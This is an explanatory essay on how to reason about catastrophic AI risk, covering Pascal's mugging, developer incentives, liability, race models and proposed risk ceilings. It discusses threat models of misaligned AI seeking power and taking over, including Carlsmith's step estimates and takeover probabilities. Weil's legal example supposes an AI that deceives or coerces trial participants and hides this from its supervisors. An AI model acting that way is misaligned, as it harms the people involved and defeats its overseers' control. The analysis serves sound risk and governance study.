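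They also considered the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They replied that nobody can describe how dropping it would cause the disaster either, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. The reply works for pencils, but it doesn't resolve the harder cases, where a danger has a possible mechanism but very little evidence.

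More arguments can reduce the risk if they are independent. Suppose an AI developer writes a safety case showing a risk of 1 in 10,000, but there is a 10% chance that the case is flawed. If it is flawed, the risk is still the 2% the developer started with. The overall risk is then about 0.2%, roughly twenty times the figure in the safety case. A second, equally good safety case that fails for completely unrelated reasons would lower the chance that both are flawed to 1% and the overall risk to about 0.03%. A second one written by the same team about the same tests would help much less.

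The formula also lowers confident predictions of disaster. If an argument implies a 99% chance of disaster but has a 20% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 5%, the overall risk is about 80%. A small chance of error barely changes a moderate estimate.

### Pascal's mugging

If a tiny chance of a vast loss can outweigh an ordinary delay or expense, it seems that anyone can justify any demand by describing a large enough loss. Yudkowsky named this problem *Pascal's mugging* in a 2007 blog post, and Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue of the same name in 2009. In the dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. When Pascal doubts him, the mugger claims magical powers and offers an enormous number of extra days of happy life.

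Suppose Pascal thinks there is a 1-in-100-quadrillion chance that the mugger is telling the truth. If the mugger offers a quintillion happy days, the offer is worth ten days on average, which is more than the wallet is worth. If Pascal lowers his estimate, the mugger can raise the offer. Almost everyone thinks Pascal should keep his wallet, but philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to say why without accepting implausible conclusions in other cases.

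#### Ignoring very small probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The idea goes back to the eighteenth century, when the naturalist Buffon suggested a cutoff of 1 in 10,000. He took this to be the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk that such men ignore. Monton thinks people may choose their own cutoffs and puts his at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is high enough to justify refusing this mugger.

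Any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and a high one has bad consequences. An American who drives ten miles has roughly a 1-in-8-million chance of dying in a crash, so seat belts would be pointless under Buffon's rule. People can also divide a large risk into pieces small enough to ignore. If a developer runs an AI for a year with a 1% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly, the risk on any one day is about 1 in 36,500. A developer who applied Buffon's cutoff each morning would never see a reason to switch the AI off. The developer could apply the cutoff to the whole year instead, but would then need a principle for deciding which risks to add together.

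The cutoff would have to be very high to affect the cases in this section. Monton's cutoff would not exclude even the 1-in-50-million limit for RHIC. Buffon's would exclude that limit and Compton's three in a million, but not a 1% risk from AI.

#### Limiting how good or bad an outcome can be

Another way to resist the mugger is to use a bounded utility function, like the ones that lowered the acceptable risk in Jones's models. If no outcome can be worth more than a certain amount, the mugger can't keep raising the offer.

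This causes a problem when the number of lives is large. Suppose the badness of losing n billion lives is 10 × (1 − e^(−n/10)), which approaches 10 but never exceeds it. Losing the first 67 million lives then counts for about as much as going from 50 billion deaths to 100 billion. That is plainly wrong to someone who thinks each death is equally bad. A much higher limit would avoid the problem for any realistic number of people, but it would also give the mugger more room to raise the offer.

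#### Accepting the conclusion

Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. Fanaticism here is the view that, however large a certain benefit is, a tiny chance of some sufficiently enormous benefit is better. Wilkinson's example is a choice between giving $2,000 to a malaria charity, which might save a life, and giving it to a speculative research project that has a tiny chance of creating a vast number of happy lives.

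One of his arguments proceeds in small steps. Most people would trade a certain benefit for a 99% chance of a hugely better one, and they would then presumably accept a slightly lower chance of something hugely better still. If every such trade is an improvement and each cuts the remaining probability by 1%, the chance falls below one in a billion after about 2,060 trades. Someone who refuses to accept odds that low has to either name a step at which no increase in the benefit can make up for a tiny drop in probability, or give up the principle that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

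Wilkinson also finds that people who reject fanaticism must sometimes let their decisions depend on irrelevant facts, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. If value is bounded, the value of helping someone today depends on how much value already exists.

The drawback of accepting fanaticism is that speculative projects with vast possible payoffs would take priority over nearly everything else, including projects that are certain to save lives. A fanatic doesn't necessarily need to pay the mugger, who may be just as likely to punish people who pay as to reward them. As with the pencil, the two possibilities might cancel out. But they would have to cancel almost exactly, because with stakes this large, the slightest reason to believe one over the other would determine whether to pay.

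### Is AI a case of Pascal's mugging?

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities that people claim are "very far from tiny". Surveys support this. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median of 3% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, gave 0.38%.

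Even the lowest of these numbers is more than a thousand times Compton's three in a million. In a population of 8.2 billion, it means about 31 million expected deaths. A person can take that risk seriously without being a fanatic, just as a person can reasonably refuse to board a plane with a 1-in-260 chance of crashing.

But the numbers are opinions, so a survey can establish that many informed people consider the risk substantial without establishing that they are right. People who study the question full-time may have been worried before they started. The experts and superforecasters discussed their disagreement for months and barely moved closer together. The surveys also predate the AI systems of 2026.

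#### Goertzel asks for the argument

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel complained about this lack of support long before the surveys. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he accepted that advanced AI had risks but objected to the institute's much stronger claim that an AGI would probably destroy humanity unless its developers had proved that its design was safe. He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had "not yet seen a clear logical argument" for that claim.

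Goertzel therefore constructed an argument himself. In this argument, an AGI without a provably safe design would probably improve itself very quickly, and would then probably end up with a mind chosen more or less at random from all possible minds. Most of those minds would not care enough about human values to keep people alive. He thought the argument made sense for anyone who accepted its premises, but he didn't accept them.

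Goertzel's complaint was fair at the time, and it matters for the mugging problem. The mugger gives no reason to believe him, and a danger asserted without an argument is much like his claim. But rejecting a premise usually means thinking it unlikely rather than impossible. If Goertzel had given each of the three steps a 25% chance, the argument would still have implied a risk of about 1.6%.

Joe Carlsmith later did this kind of calculation in detail, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He divided the argument into six steps and estimated the chance of each by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

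| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan and act with advanced abilities | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in very harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
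| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The calculation provides the clear argument Goertzel asked for, because a critic can now say which step is wrong. But small disagreements add up, and someone who made the probability of every step a fifth lower than Carlsmith did would get 1.3%. Using many steps can also make the product too low if the steps are more closely connected than they seem, or too high if the list leaves out some way for things to go right.

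#### When the tiny probabilities come back

A decision can still face the Pascal's mugging objection when the total risk is one percent or more, because what matters is how much the decision changes that risk. The lab that could wait a year expected the delay to reduce the risk by a full percentage point and needed a reduction of only 0.12 percentage points to break even, so the objection does not apply to its decision.

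A single engineer who adds one more safety test might lower the risk of human extinction by one in a billion, which would still save eight of the people alive today on average. Adding the test resembles voting in a large election, where one vote is very unlikely to matter but many votes together decide the result. It would be odd to call voting a case of Pascal's mugging, in which someone is exploited with the promise of a tiny chance at a huge payoff, so a small probability alone doesn't seem enough reason to dismiss the test.

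The reasoning becomes doubtful when a very small change in risk is multiplied by an astronomical number of future lives. In his later paper on existential risk, Bostrom estimated that the Earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ more human lives, and concluded that lowering the risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth more than saving 100 million people. By the same reasoning, lowering it by 1 in 10¹⁵ is worth ten lives. Nobody can tell whether an extra meeting or blog post changes the risk by that much, or even whether it raises or lowers it. A developer who justifies an expensive delay with such numbers is in Pascal's position, unlike one who justifies it with a measurable reduction in the risk to living people.

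### Does not knowing count for or against caution?

In a March 2023 blog post, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the results of a truly radical technology. People who saw the first printing presses could not have predicted what would follow, good or bad. He wrote that extinction by AI was a distant possibility, but so was every other specific future. He did not think any one of them should dominate the decision, and he favoured going ahead with AI.

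Scott Alexander replied within days, accusing Cowen of the *safe uncertainty fallacy*, the argument that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He gave the example of an alien starship approaching Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, and nobody would find that comforting. He added that someone who knows nothing about whether a statement is true should give it a 50% chance, which would be an alarming probability for human extinction.

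He was right that ignorance is not evidence of safety, but the 50% isn't a sensible estimate for AI. Someone could divide the future into two possibilities, extinction and survival, or into a hundred, of which extinction is one. Treating the possibilities as equally likely gives a 50% risk in the first case and 1% in the second, and someone who knows nothing about AI has no reason to prefer either division. Both men had to rely on comparisons. Cowen compared AI with earlier technologies, none of which had wiped out humanity. A worried reader might look instead at what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. Choosing between these comparisons requires knowledge of AI itself.

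People who admit that their reasoning may be wrong should move their estimates of the risk towards the middle, whether they were sure of safety or of doom. Cowen's argument therefore has some force against Yudkowsky, who considers disaster almost certain, and very little against someone who puts the risk at 5%.

If people can't foresee the effects of AI, they may not be able to foresee the effects of delaying it either. A pause might give researchers time to make AI safe, or it might let a more reckless developer take the lead. A developer who has no idea which is more likely can't claim that delay reduces the risk, and so can't use that claim to justify the lost time and added expense.

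A developer who is unsure how much risk a year of safety work would remove, but can put odds on it, can still calculate the expected reduction. If the work is equally likely to remove one percentage point of risk or none, the expected reduction is half a point, about four times what the lab needed to justify the delay. The developer would have to be almost 88% sure that the work would achieve nothing for the year to be a bad investment.

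## Does a developer's own calculation match the world's?

Most of the calculations so far have included everyone's gains and losses. A developer that counts only its own gains and losses can reach a very different answer, even if it estimates the danger correctly. It collects only part of the value of a safe AI, and if everyone dies, it loses at most its own assets and the lives of its own people.

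### One launch, two sets of losses

Take the lab that could either launch today with a 2% chance of killing everyone or spend a year and $10 billion to cut that chance to 1%. Suppose a safe AI would be worth $100 trillion to the world, of which the lab would collect $2 trillion. If everyone died, the world would lose 8.2 billion lives, which the lab valued at $820 trillion. The lab would lose $1 trillion in assets and its 5,000 employees, whose lives add $71 billion even at $14.2 million each.

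If a safe launch gains G and a catastrophe loses D, launching has a better expected value than never launching when the risk is below

G / (G + D)

A year's delay costs the world $1.01 trillion, made up of the lab's $10 billion budget and $1 trillion in postponed benefits. The lab pays the whole budget but bears only 2% of the loss from postponed benefits, or $20 billion.

| | The world | The lab |
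|---|---|---|
| Gain from a safe AI | $100 trillion | $2 trillion |
| Loss if everyone dies | $820 trillion | $1.07 trillion |
| Highest acceptable risk, if the alternative is never launching | 11% | 65% |
| Cost of a year's delay | $1.01 trillion | $30 billion |
| Value of cutting the risk from 2% to 1% | $9.2 trillion | $31 billion |
| Break-even risk reduction | 0.11 points | 0.98 points |

The delay's benefit to the world is nine times its cost, but the lab only just breaks even. If waiting also gave a rival a 1-in-100 chance of taking the lab's $2 trillion, the delay would cost the lab another $20 billion on average, so the lab would launch without waiting. This could happen even if nobody at the lab was careless or mistaken. The lab's employees could die too, but they make up only one in 1.6 million of the people at risk.

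Most people who run companies care at least a little about everyone else. If the lab counted other people's gains and losses just 1% as much as its own, the highest risk it would accept would fall from 65% to 24%. The year's delay would be worth about $122 billion to the lab and cost about $40 billion, so it would wait.

### Why lawsuits can't close the gap

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a *negative externality*, and the standard remedy is to make whoever causes it pay. Tort law does this for ordinary accidents by letting injured people sue for compensation. But no one can sue after human extinction, and compensation also fails for much smaller disasters. If an AI killed a million people, damages at $14.2 million each would come to $14.2 trillion. The lab would go bankrupt, and it would lose no more money if the AI killed ten million. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*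 points out that a company in this position has no further financial reason to care how much worse the harm could get.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. Courts would award *punitive damages*, which are added to compensation, for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. In his example, an AI running a clinical trial deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, at $100,000 each, so compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. It would therefore award the plaintiffs another $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million each.

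The $2 billion award makes the developer bear the full expected loss only if a small accident was almost certain to happen. If only one in ten such systems ever had a small accident, the award would have to be $20 billion. Charging developers for the risk of extinction is even harder. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $820 trillion is an expected loss of $820 million, which a large company could pay, but a 0.2% chance is an expected loss of $1.64 trillion, more than the lab in the example owns. The proposal therefore works best for risks well below those that most worry AI researchers.

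It would also require a change in American law. Courts award punitive damages for malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI accidents. Courts are also reluctant to award a large multiple of the compensation, and in Weil's example the multiple is 200. Weil adds in his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that courts have no precedent for charging a company for harm that never happened. He thinks legislation is more likely to succeed than waiting for judges. He would also apply *strict liability*, under which injured people don't have to prove that the developer was negligent.

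A jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't occur. Weil admits this is difficult, but argues that any policy for reducing the risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed. In that respect a court is better placed than a regulator who has to act before the accident.

A more serious problem is that the worst systems may give no warning. In the discussion under the summary, Weil agreed that his scheme would work poorly if developers expected few near misses, and that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much to reduce catastrophic risk. His answer is to make damages depend heavily on whether preventing the small accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

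Weil would also require developers to buy insurance, so that a cautious insurer would have to approve each dangerous system. But an insurer wouldn't have to pay after extinction either, so its premiums would reflect only the claims it expected from survivors. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is supposed to protect through its effect on the cost of insurance.

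American politicians have recently taken up liability. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would help outsiders sue an AI's developer. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, though who should pay is still disputed. Easier lawsuits would give developers a stronger reason to prevent accidents like the Hugging Face breach, but would do much less to deter a failure that left no one able to sue.

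A developer also can't be held liable for making others hurry. Weil imagines that Meta releases a model openly, Chinese labs learn from it, OpenAI speeds up in response, and an OpenAI system then causes harm. No court would plausibly hold Meta responsible.

### "Someone else will build it anyway"

A developer may accept that its AI is too dangerous and still launch it, because it expects a worse developer to launch one otherwise. Even an unselfish developer could make this argument, since it concerns the world's losses as well as the developer's own. The argument is a more respectable version of the fear of rivals that Yudkowsky noticed among AI researchers.

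Suppose a developer's AI has a 10% chance of causing an unrecoverable outcome. If the developer abstains, there is an 80% chance that a rival will launch an AI with a 15% risk. The total risk is then

0.8 × 15% = 12%

so launching looks safer. But suppose that abstaining makes an agreement between the two more likely, and the chance that the rival launches falls to 50%. The risk from abstaining is then 0.5 × 15% = 7.5%, and abstaining is safer. The two options are equal when the rival has a 67% chance of launching, so the developer's restraint has to influence the rival only moderately to be worthwhile.

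A developer can also easily get this argument wrong in its own favour. Suppose two developers each believe that their own AI has a 10% risk and the other's has 15%, when both have 12.5%. Each launches because it thinks this lowers the risk from 12% (80% of 15%) to 10%. In reality, launching raises the risk from 10% (80% of 12.5%) to 12.5%.

The example leaves out several things that could change the answer:

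- It assumes that launching first stops the rival. If the rival still has an 80% chance of launching its own AI afterwards, with the same 15% risk, the total risk from launching is about 21%.
- The rival may need more time. If its risk falls by 10% a year and it launches three years later, the risk from abstaining is about 8.7% instead of 12%.
- If neither developer launches, people lose the benefits of AI for as long as that lasts, including any lives it would have saved.
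- The two AIs may differ in what happens if they work. A developer may fear a rival's success because of what the rival would do with an obedient AI.

The chance of an agreement depends on what the developers want. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful".

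In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so a promise to stop is worthless unless someone enforces it. If Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said, their situation is different, because each would want to stop if the other did. Each would still need to know that the other had stopped.

### How racing teams give up safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which teams can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

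A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has only added ε to the risk. The gain and the cost are equal when s × e / µ = 1/n, or

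s = µ / (e × n)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams or more enmity means less safety, while a larger µ means more safety, because taking risks helps less when skill matters more.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when e = 1 and µ = 3, so that the gap between the best and worst possible teams is three times what a team could gain by dropping all precautions:

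| What each team knows | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Only its own capability | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| Every team's capability | 30% | 40% | 54% |

Information makes this race more dangerous because teams can see when cutting safety would benefit them. If all teams' capabilities are public, the leader has to take enough risk that the second team would not gain by taking more. A leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% risk of disaster.

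Reducing enmity greatly lowers the risk. If e falls from 1 to 0.5, the risks in the five-team column fall to 0%, 17% and 33%. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

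There is some evidence that people behave like this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players chose between safe and unsafe development. Players were much more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. But a game can't show how a company would behave with its future at stake.

### Racing for something not worth having

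*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a working AI is always worth having. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that companies may race even when AGI has a negative expected value for them, if the market is larger than a critical size.

Suppose safe AGI is worth 10 to the company that builds it first, and a catastrophe is worth −20 to every company. If the chance of catastrophe is 40%, AGI is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average even to the winner, so all the companies would prefer that nobody built it. But if four companies are already racing, a fifth that stays out loses 8 on average from the catastrophe and gains nothing. If it joins, it has a one-in-five chance of winning, which adds 0.2 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.2. It does better by joining unless staying out would lower the chance of catastrophe by more than six percentage points.

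Dziuda gives essentially this explanation in UChicago Harris's (2026) account of the research. It could explain why AI company leaders warn about the technology while investing billions in it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone. A company may also benefit from credibly committing to go slowly, because its rivals then have less reason to hurry.

In this model, companies divide their resources between speed and safety, and they put a larger share into speed when there are more of them. Mergers can therefore reduce the risk. Limiting each company's computing power always delays AGI, but if there are few companies, it can make the eventual AGI more dangerous because they would have used some of the lost computing power for safety.

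#### When can rivals slow down together?

Companies can also watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms in the model care only about those profits, and they would be more cautious if they also cared about other people's losses.

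Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 10% and lowers its rival's by 5%, and safety research advances at half the firms' full speed. Suppose also that the risk is constant whenever the leading AI is ahead of safety. Racing together instead of keeping pace with safety then makes each firm's profits grow about 2.5 percentage points faster a year. A firm that slows down alone gives up 5 points. The result depends on how the yearly risk compares with these two numbers:

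- Below 2.5%, the firms can't sustain a slower pace, because both earn more by racing.
- Between 2.5% and 5%, both racing and keeping pace are stable. Each firm will go slowly if it expects the other to, and will race if it expects the other to race.
- Above 5%, keeping pace is stable and racing forever is not, because a firm would rather slow down even if its rival kept going.

A 2% yearly risk is therefore too small to slow these firms down, though over ten years it adds up to an 18% chance of disaster. If safety research advanced faster, at three-quarters of full speed, the two cutoffs would halve, and the firms could sustain a slower pace at a 2% risk.

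Secrecy makes it harder for the firms to keep to the slower pace, because one can build up a lead before its rival notices. If they discount future profits at 6% a year and the yearly risk is 2.6%, they can keep to that pace only if each can see the other's work within about 14 months. If the risk is 3%, they can do so even with a lag of almost six years. In this example, transparency matters most when the firms have only a weak interest in slowing down.

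#### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also study firms that can never restart development once they stop. They assume that only further development is risky, and that the risk rises as the technology advances. Suppose another year of development would raise a firm's profits by 2% through a better product, and by another 5% through customers taken from an equally advanced rival. The firms may then continue until the risk reaches 7% a year, while a firm with no customers to take would stop at 2%. Neither firm actually gains the extra 5%, because both are developing at the same speed.

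Neither firm goes beyond this point if each can see immediately when the other stops, but if they find out slowly, both may continue until disaster is certain. If each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be one that never stops, every equilibrium (a pair of plans in which neither firm would gain by changing only its own) ends in disaster.

Better monitoring doesn't always help. At intermediate levels of trust, faster news can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Information is still generally more helpful here than in *Racing to the Precipice*, because a firm that stops can lead its rival to stop too. In that paper, each team chooses its level of safety only once, so learning about a rival can only affect how much the team undercuts it on safety.

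These models depend on invented profits and risks and don't estimate how dangerous the actual race is, but they are more useful for distinguishing the reasons for haste. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates impatience, the harm a lab's risk does to others, and the contest for first place. Making a lab pay for the harm would address only the second. A speed limit on every competitor would also restrain the contest, but the leader can't wait indefinitely for rivals outside the regulator's reach.

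### The most optimistic developer decides

Developers who want only the common good may still launch too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member can take some action alone, and does so if they think it will do more good than harm. If their errors are independent, the member who most overestimates the benefits decides for everyone.

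Auctions have a similar problem, the *winner's curse*. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

Suppose launching an AI has a true value of −1 to the world. Each developer's estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates are within 1 of the truth. Any one developer has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that the launch would be good. If p is that chance, the probability that at least one of N developers launches is

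1 − (1 − p)^N

This is 50% with four developers and 82% with ten. The developers' estimates are right on average, and none of them is selfish.

The calculation overstates the problem if developers make the same mistakes. They read the same research and hire from one another, so their errors are probably related. If they always made the same error, the chance of a bad launch would stay at 16% no matter how many developers there were.

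#### What a cautious developer can do

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that developers first share their evidence and reasoning. That may not be enough, because people often still disagree afterwards. Sharing can also be dangerous if the information could do harm.

A developer can also correct for the curse on its own, by estimating the launch's value on the assumption that everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model, where good and bad launches are equally likely beforehand, four developers should each launch only if their estimate is above 1 instead of above 0. This cuts the chance that any of them launches an AI with a true value of −1 from 50% to about 9%. At least one would still launch an AI with a true value of +1 about 94% of the time.

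If such calculations are too difficult, developers can let someone else decide, even someone chosen arbitrarily, such as the tallest person in the group. A majority vote is better. If five developers each act alone, the AI worth −1 has a 58% chance of being launched, compared with 3% if they decide by majority vote. Laws can also take the decision away from individual developers within a country, though the most permissive country may then decide for the rest. Developers can also agree voluntarily to wait, as biologists did in 1974 when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they agreed on safety guidelines the following year.

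Requiring everyone's agreement would create the opposite problem, since the most pessimistic developer could block a good launch. With five developers, an AI worth +1 would have a 58% chance of being vetoed.

#### Are mavericks usually right?

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without society's consent. Bostrom and colleagues had already considered Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against publication. They reply that people may remember the times when acting alone succeeded more easily than the times when it failed, and that strong pressure to conform may have held back too many good ideas in the past.

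A good record would also be weak evidence about unrecoverable outcomes, because people could survive the mavericks' mistakes. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released about a dozen rabbits in Australia for hunting, thinking they could do little harm. Their descendants became a major pest, but Australians survived and could deal with them.

The curse gets worse when developers have private reasons to launch. Suppose each of the five collects enough of the gains to launch whenever its estimate is above −1. Each then has a 50% chance of launching the AI worth −1, and the chance that at least one does is 97%. A vote among them would approve the launch 50% of the time, up from 3% without the private gains, because voting corrects their separate mistakes but not an interest they all share. Bostrom and colleagues mention the possibility of giving everyone affected a vote, which for an unrecoverable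 outcome would mean everyone alive.

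## What limits on risk have been proposed or adopted?

A *risk ceiling* is a maximum permitted probability of an unrecoverable outcome, per month, per system or in total. Regulators set numerical safety limits for aircraft and nuclear reactors, and several people have suggested limits for AI. A developer working under a ceiling has to stop if the risk is above it, and doesn't have to decide whether the benefits of a launch justify the risk.

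### Why fix a limit in advance?

If developers always calculated honestly and accurately, a ceiling on risk could only make their decisions worse. In an earlier example, successive years of safety work cut a lab's risk from 2% to 1%, then to 0.7% and 0.6%, and the best time to launch was at 0.7%. A ceiling of 1% would let the lab launch a year too soon, saving $1.01 trillion but forgoing a reduction in risk worth $2.46 trillion. A ceiling of 0.1% might prevent it from ever launching. A ceiling also doesn't depend on the AI's benefits, so the same limit applies to an AI that could cure most diseases and one that writes advertisements.

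The argument for a ceiling is that developers may miscalculate or consider only their own interests. The lab that counted only its own gains and losses would have accepted a 65% risk when the world should have accepted 11%. Yudkowsky let his estimate of the danger rise from nothing to 20% without changing his schedule. That would have been harder if he had written down a limit of 5% at the start. Outsiders can also check a published limit more easily than a private weighing of gains and losses, and rivals can plan around it.

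Governments often set safety limits only after disasters. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* gives the example of American dams. Congress passed a safety law for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures earlier in the decade. Nobody could set a limit after an unrecoverable failure, so someone has to choose the limit without having seen such a failure.

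A regulator can also use both methods. British safety regulators forbid risks above a certain level, but below it they still expect operators to keep adding precautions until the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Under such a rule, the lab at 1% would still have to do its second year of work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) likewise recommends considering an AI's benefits alongside its risks, but warns that they are still too hard to estimate for a useful comparison.

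### How the proposed numbers compare

Arthur Compton's reported limit for the atomic bomb was three in a million. Scott Aaronson gave a much higher limit for AI while he was working on safety at OpenAI. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he defines his "Faust parameter" as the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and says it might be as high as 2%. The formula for the highest acceptable risk, G / (G + D), would then put the value of those answers (G) at about one forty-ninth of the value of what the catastrophe would destroy (D).

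Some readers mistook the 2% for his estimate of the danger. He then estimated the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction, which also happened to be about 2%. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured continuing AI research "with extreme caution". A reader asked how extreme caution differed from regular caution, a question that a ceiling on risk would answer definitely.

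In 2025, Max Tegmark and three colleagues at MIT proposed the *Compton constant*, the probability that a race to build AGI ends with humans losing control of the Earth. Tegmark estimates that it is above 90%. He wants companies to calculate it before they build AGI, as physicists calculated the risk that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere. The constant measures risk but doesn't set a limit, so a company that calculated it would still need a maximum acceptable probability to compare it with.

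The highest proposed limit comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a 1% existential risk per company per month. The next table compares it with the official limits for aircraft and reactors:

| Limit | Failure it covers | As stated | Over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation regulator | Catastrophic failure of an aircraft | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour | 1 in 114,000 if the aircraft never landed |
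| US nuclear regulator's guideline | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI Futures Project's example | Irreversible AI takeover | 1% per company per month | 11% for one company, 30% for three |
| Compton | Global catastrophe from the bomb | 3 in 1 million | Not yearly |
| Aaronson | Existential catastrophe | Up to 2% | Not yearly |

Compton and Aaronson each considered a single gamble, so their numbers have no yearly equivalent. They can still be compared with the monthly limit by calculating how long companies at that limit would take to reach them. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk, their combined risk would exceed Aaronson's 2% in about three weeks and Compton's three in a million in under five minutes.

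The official limits also cover much smaller disasters than an AI takeover, and they apply to many aircraft and reactors. If 10,000 aircraft were in the air at any time, the aviation limit would allow about one catastrophic failure every 11 years. Investigators could then find the cause, and airlines could fix the other aircraft. Nobody could do the same after an AI takeover, so one would expect the limit for AI to be much lower. Kent scaled a British nuclear limit up to the world's population and got 1 in 10¹⁵ a year.

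### Where the 1% comes from

The AI Futures Project based its 1% figure on what it thought the United States could achieve without letting China take the lead, not on how much risk people should accept. In its example, companies racing at full speed take 18 months to get from an AI that automates all software engineering to one that beats top experts at almost every intellectual task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time. Good regulation could reduce that chance to around 40%, which works out to roughly 1% per month for each of three companies.

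The AI Futures Project calls this limit "enormously high" by the standards of aviation, and it is also far above the risks that were acceptable in the earlier models. Jones's highest acceptable risk for 10% growth was 4.9% in total, with relative risk aversion of 2, and the lab's example gave 11% for the world. Someone who accepts those figures and believes the 40% should want nobody to build the AI. The 1% limit makes sense only as a way to reduce the damage if the alternative is a race.

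The total risk that a monthly limit allows also depends on how long the limit applies. If three companies each run a 1% risk a month, the total risk reaches 40% after 17 months. If regulation stretched the 18 months to 30, the same limit would allow a total risk of about 60%. The AI Futures Project expects the early months to be safer than average and would therefore set the monthly maximum above 1%, which makes a limit on the total even more important.

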